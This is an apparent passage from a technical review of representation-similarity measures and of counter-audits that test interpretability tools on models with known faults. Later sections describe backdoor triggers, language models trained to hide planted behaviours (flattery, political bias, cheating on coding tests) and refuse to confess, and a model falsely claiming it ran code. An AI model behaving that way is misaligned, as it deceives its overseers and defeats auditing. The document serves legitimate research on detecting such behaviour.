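It is also unclear why the method works. The numbers added in step 2 cancel out, so the final score depends only on the product of the centred tables. If all eight layers had the same directions with the same variances, this product would weight each direction by the sixteenth power of its variance, whereas CKA uses the square. Real layers differ, but the measure probably depends even more heavily than CKA on large directions, and the 2021 paper blamed this dependence for CKA's poor results on HANS. Something else may therefore limit single-layer CKA on Antonymy, such as noise specific to each layer.

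Results on the ReSi tests are uneven. For BERT on SST-2, the combined measure scores 0.43 on the accuracy test, the best of any measure. For BERT on MNLI it scores −0.09, although the 2021 challenge models were also fine-tuned on MNLI. Khandait and Gerken chose different layers for different tests and architectures. For BERT, they used five layers spread through the network for accuracy and the last two for individual predictions. With only ten networks, choosing layers this way can raise a score by luck. The results on the 2021 challenge set avoid this problem because they use every layer.

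### How much similarity to expect by chance

None of these tests measures what score two unrelated representations would get, which can be surprisingly high for CKA. If two layers of $d$ neurons produce independent random noise on $n$ inputs, their CKA similarity is about $d/(n+d)$. This is 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2024 paper on this bias, traces the dependence on width to the diagonal of the table, where each input is compared with itself, and removes this dependence by leaving out the diagonal.

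Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, published a correction in February 2026 that works for any measure. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its response to a photograph of a dog might be paired with the other network's response to a car, and recompute the similarity. Repeating this, for instance 200 times, shows what scores arise when no real correspondence exists. The method takes roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold $\tau$ and converts the real score $s$ to

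$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for a measure with a maximum of 1. A raw similarity of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.6 becomes 0.25, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

Scores are also inflated when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely. In each round of shuffling, the correction applies the same shuffle to all layers and takes the best match again. It then sets the threshold from these best scores.

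Gröger and colleagues used this correction to re-examine the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even when one network handles images and another text. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Much of the apparent convergence had come from larger models being wider and deeper.

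Measures based on neighbours gave stable scores. Mutual nearest neighbours, the share of each input's ten closest inputs that are the same in both networks, stayed near 0.85. Its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the layer, and is about 0.01 here. Gröger's team therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

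That contrast may partly reflect the choice of measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can fall even when two networks rank all distances between inputs in the same order, because stretching the distances unevenly changes the score. The paper adds that the difference between the CKA and neighbour trends may also depend on correcting a maximum over layers.

The correction matters most for comparisons between networks of different sizes. It has less effect on the rankings in the 2021 benchmark, because every comparison within a subtask used layers of equal width and nobody searched for the best match.

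### When representation and function come apart

A more basic objection is that no comparison of activations can reveal what a network does with them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, whose output is $W_2W_1x$ for an input $x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x .$$

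One can therefore rotate and stretch the hidden representation freely, provided the second layer undoes the change. The output stays exactly the same, but CKA and Procrustes distances can become large. Conversely, two networks with the same hidden representation can compute different outputs if their second layers differ.

CCA is unaffected by any such $Q$, which was the original argument for using it. But Braun and colleagues describe other changes that do affect it. For example, one can add neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. These neurons can respond to anything without affecting the output, and a measure computed only from activations cannot distinguish them from neurons the network uses.

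Duplicating neurons distorts the other measures. Replacing one neuron with many identical copies and dividing its outgoing weight among them does not change the output. Yet in a layer of 100 equally active, uncorrelated neurons, copying one of them enough times drives CKA similarity towards 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplication alone can reduce CKA similarity to zero.

To show how freely a nonlinear network's hidden activations can vary, Braun's team altered the weights of a network trained to recognise handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for every image in the training set.

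These cases are constructed, and the analysis also indicates when ordinary training should avoid them. If a linear network solves a task with the smallest possible weights, the training data completely determine its table of similarities between inputs, which is what CKA compares. The table is also fixed for networks that tolerate random changes to their weights, but not for networks that merely perform well on new data or tolerate noisy inputs. Training often favours small weights, so separately trained networks may resemble each other more than solving the task requires.

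Ding and colleagues judged a measure by whether it correlated consistently with many behaviours. They never required that equal function guarantee equal representations, and a correlation can hold despite exceptions. If the networks people train rarely contain elephants or thousands of copied neurons, a measure can still be a useful guide to how those networks behave.

This answers the objection only for networks like those tested, and only to the extent that the correlations hold. They hold for large differences, such as between trained and untrained networks, but across seeds they are often weak and vary by task. A correlation over many pairs also gives little assurance about a single pair, especially if someone may have altered one of the networks to change its score.

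The standard also requires a measure to predict behaviour. A researcher studying whether two networks reach the same answers in different ways would want a measure to detect some differences that do not affect the answers, but the 2021 benchmark would count detecting them as an error.

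## Checking other interpretability tools on models with known behaviour

Researchers build many interpretability tools to audit models, that is, to find problems that ordinary testing would miss. Ding and colleagues point out at the end of their 2021 paper that it is often unclear which properties of a model such a tool reliably detects. They propose a counter-audit, in which researchers collect models known to behave differently and check whether the tool's output reflects the differences, as their benchmark did for similarity measures.

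Ding and colleagues' main example of a further counter-audit uses backdoored models, which have been deliberately trained to misclassify any input containing a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph. A tool that explains such a model's predictions should reveal the trigger. They also suggest deleting principal components to check saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter most to a network's answer.

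### Auditing visualizations

A year later, two of the three researchers ran such a check in *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022), which tested five methods that turn a network's processing of a photograph into a picture. One, Caricatures, generates a new image that exaggerates whatever a layer responded to in the original. Another, Integrated Gradients, measures each pixel's contribution to the network's answer by adding up its influence as the photograph fades in from a blank image.

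They applied the methods to 12 normal ResNet-50s and 24 anomalous ones from seven families. ResNet-50s are larger than the ResNets in the 2021 benchmark. Some of the anomalous networks had backdoors, and some relied on spurious features, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in training but are otherwise unrelated to it. Others were trained without certain classes, or on photographs with blurred faces. Some relied on shape more than usual, and some were adversarially trained, meaning they were trained on images altered to cause errors.

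The test asks whether an anomalous network's pictures differ from the normal networks' pictures by more than those differ among themselves. Let $v(f,x)$ be the picture a method produces for network $f$ and photograph $x$, let $f_1,\dots,f_N$ be the normal networks, and let $d$ be a distance between pictures. The anomaly score is

$$s(f,x)=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d\big(v(f,x),v(f_i,x)\big)}{\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d\big(v(f_i,x),v(f_j,x)\big)} .$$

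A score near 1 means that the network looks like a normal network. The method detects an anomalous network if its score stands out from the variation among normal networks.

Suppose the pictures from three normal networks are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 apart, an average of 0.20. A suspect network at an average distance of 0.30 from them scores 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, and another at 0.21 scores 1.05. The normal networks, each scored against the other two, range from 0.86 to 1.17, so the first suspect stands out, while the second could easily be normal.

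All five methods detected the stark anomalies, those that clearly lower a network's accuracy, apart from a few adversarially trained networks. This is a modest success, since an auditor could have noticed the lower accuracy with an ordinary test set. The subtler anomalies gave much worse results:

| Anomaly | Caricatures | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 100% | 17% |
| Spurious features | 25% | 100% |
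| Missing classes | 0% | 0% |
| Blurred faces | 0% | 0% |

The other three methods also failed to detect any of the networks with missing classes or blurred faces. Like PWCCA and CKA, Caricatures and Integrated Gradients have nearly opposite weaknesses, so an auditor who relied on only one would overlook an entire type of fault.

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the methods could pick out the inputs on which a network misbehaves. This matters most for backdoors, because a backdoored network acts normally unless the input contains the trigger. A useful method should produce more unusual pictures for the affected photographs than for the rest. However, 54% of the results fell between 40% and 60%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Even a method that flags a network as odd may therefore give an auditor little help in finding the inputs that cause the problem.

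### How hard the test is

*Auditing Visualizations* discusses whether its tests are easy or hard, and there are reasons for both answers. The tests are easy in that any measurable difference between pictures counts, even if nobody could say what it meant. They also supply a dozen normal networks for comparison, which an auditor of a single new model may not have. A method that fails under these conditions seems unlikely to do better in a real audit.

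But the failures depend on how the distance between pictures is measured, and a person might notice differences that the measure misses. Denain and Steinhardt used LPIPS, which compares two images by how a trained network responds to them and was designed to match human judgements of similarity. People don't usually compare heat maps or caricatures, so LPIPS may match their judgements less well on these images. When Denain and Steinhardt repeated the analysis with VGG and SqueezeNet as the network inside LPIPS, a few detection results changed but the overall pattern held, though all the versions could miss the same differences.

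Asking people avoids this problem. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 and had 1,000 participants look for the triggers. Four triggers were patches pasted into a photograph, four were changes of style, such as giving the whole image the texture of elephant skin, and four were everyday objects. For example, a fork in a photograph could make the network answer "cicada". Casper and colleagues cite the Berkeley work on visualizations only as related research.

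Nine methods generated images meant to reveal each trigger. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method brought participants above 50% overall, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing images from all nine methods together gave the best result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods under favourable conditions, with photographs that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to highlight the patch better than a simple edge detector. The distance measure in *Auditing Visualizations* is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for its poor results, although the two studies tested mostly different methods.

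Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors may be easier to find than natural faults, because training creates an unusually strong link between trigger and response. If so, finding planted faults doesn't show that a tool can find natural ones, though missing them is evidence that it can't.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

By 2026 researchers were running the same kind of check on language models at a much larger scale. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) traces its approach to "auditing games", in which teams try to uncover a behaviour planted in a model. It does not cite either Berkeley paper.

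They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This made four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

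The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right. Each combination of target and tool got 16 runs. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most successful tools had a helper model write many varied prompts, and the auditor read the target's responses without looking inside the model. These three tools scored between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activations helped only on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They averaged 46.9% on this group, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession.

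Some of the failures came from the auditor's use of the tools. In a model that cheats on coding tests, sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into nameable features, showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. *Auditing Visualizations* tested only whether a tool's output differs for an anomalous model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether an auditor can get from that output to the right answer. This is closer to what the tools are for, but a low score may be due to the auditor as much as to the tool.

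A counter-audit also depends on the model actually having the planted behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the tool may not be at fault.

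### The effect of how a behaviour was planted

Models are also harder to compare when their behaviours differ in strength. If document-trained models show their behaviour more often, they may be easier to audit for that reason alone. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore adjusted the training so that models with the same planted quirk showed it about equally often when prompted. The three quirks were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They built 61 models with seven training methods, and trained 96 more to imitate the outputs of models that already had a quirk.

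How easily a tool could find a quirk still depended heavily on how the model was trained. They tested activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, using prompts unrelated to the quirk. An investigator using the oracle's answers identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the imitators. The rate fell to 10.8% when the quirk was mixed into a model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

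No simple rule explains which models are harder for the oracles. In eight comparisons, diluting the training data with unrelated examples lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. The ranking of training methods also changed from quirk to quirk, so a tool's score on models trained with only one method may reflect the method more than the tool. Szablewski and colleagues tested only small models, with about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

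Their strongest results generally came from comparing the altered model's activations with those of the original. *Auditing Visualizations* also needed normal networks for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural counterpart for such a comparison, so good scores in these tests may overstate what a tool can do in practice.

### From planted to natural behaviour

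Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They looked for odd responses to mostly real user prompts and found the causes by editing the prompts. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts because of the input names. When the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, it misread the range in only one of 30.

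They turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A predictor, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. The test follows Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), a group that included Steinhardt, in holding that a good explanation should help someone predict what a model would do in a slightly different case.

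The score was AUROC, here the chance that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one. Without tools, the predictor scored 0.814. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes activations in plain language had all helped in earlier auditing games, but with them the predictor scored between 0.808 and 0.812. Two other predictor models didn't improve either, and one did much worse with two of the tools.

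Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the tools reveal. Narrow training often makes a planted behaviour show up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so the auditor needs to know that it is the cause. The plain-language tool's output identified the cause as such for only three of the 479 true claims examined.

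However, the two kinds of test also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the predictor already knew the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. Some of the lost benefit may therefore come from the change of task. Running the same task on both planted and natural behaviours would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the type of behaviour.

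Kane and colleagues come closer to that with a method that trains the model instead of reading its activations. They train a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, because they expect a model already inclined towards it to learn it sooner. The method distinguished the original Qwen3-14B from all seven of the AuditBench models they kept.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search for prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes outputs false claims that it has run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as many false claims about running code as full training did, by a judge model's score, and none of full training's effect on the other two behaviours. This is encouraging evidence that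 success on planted behaviours can carry over to natural ones, but the auditor must already suspect a behaviour to write the examples, and Kane's team did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.
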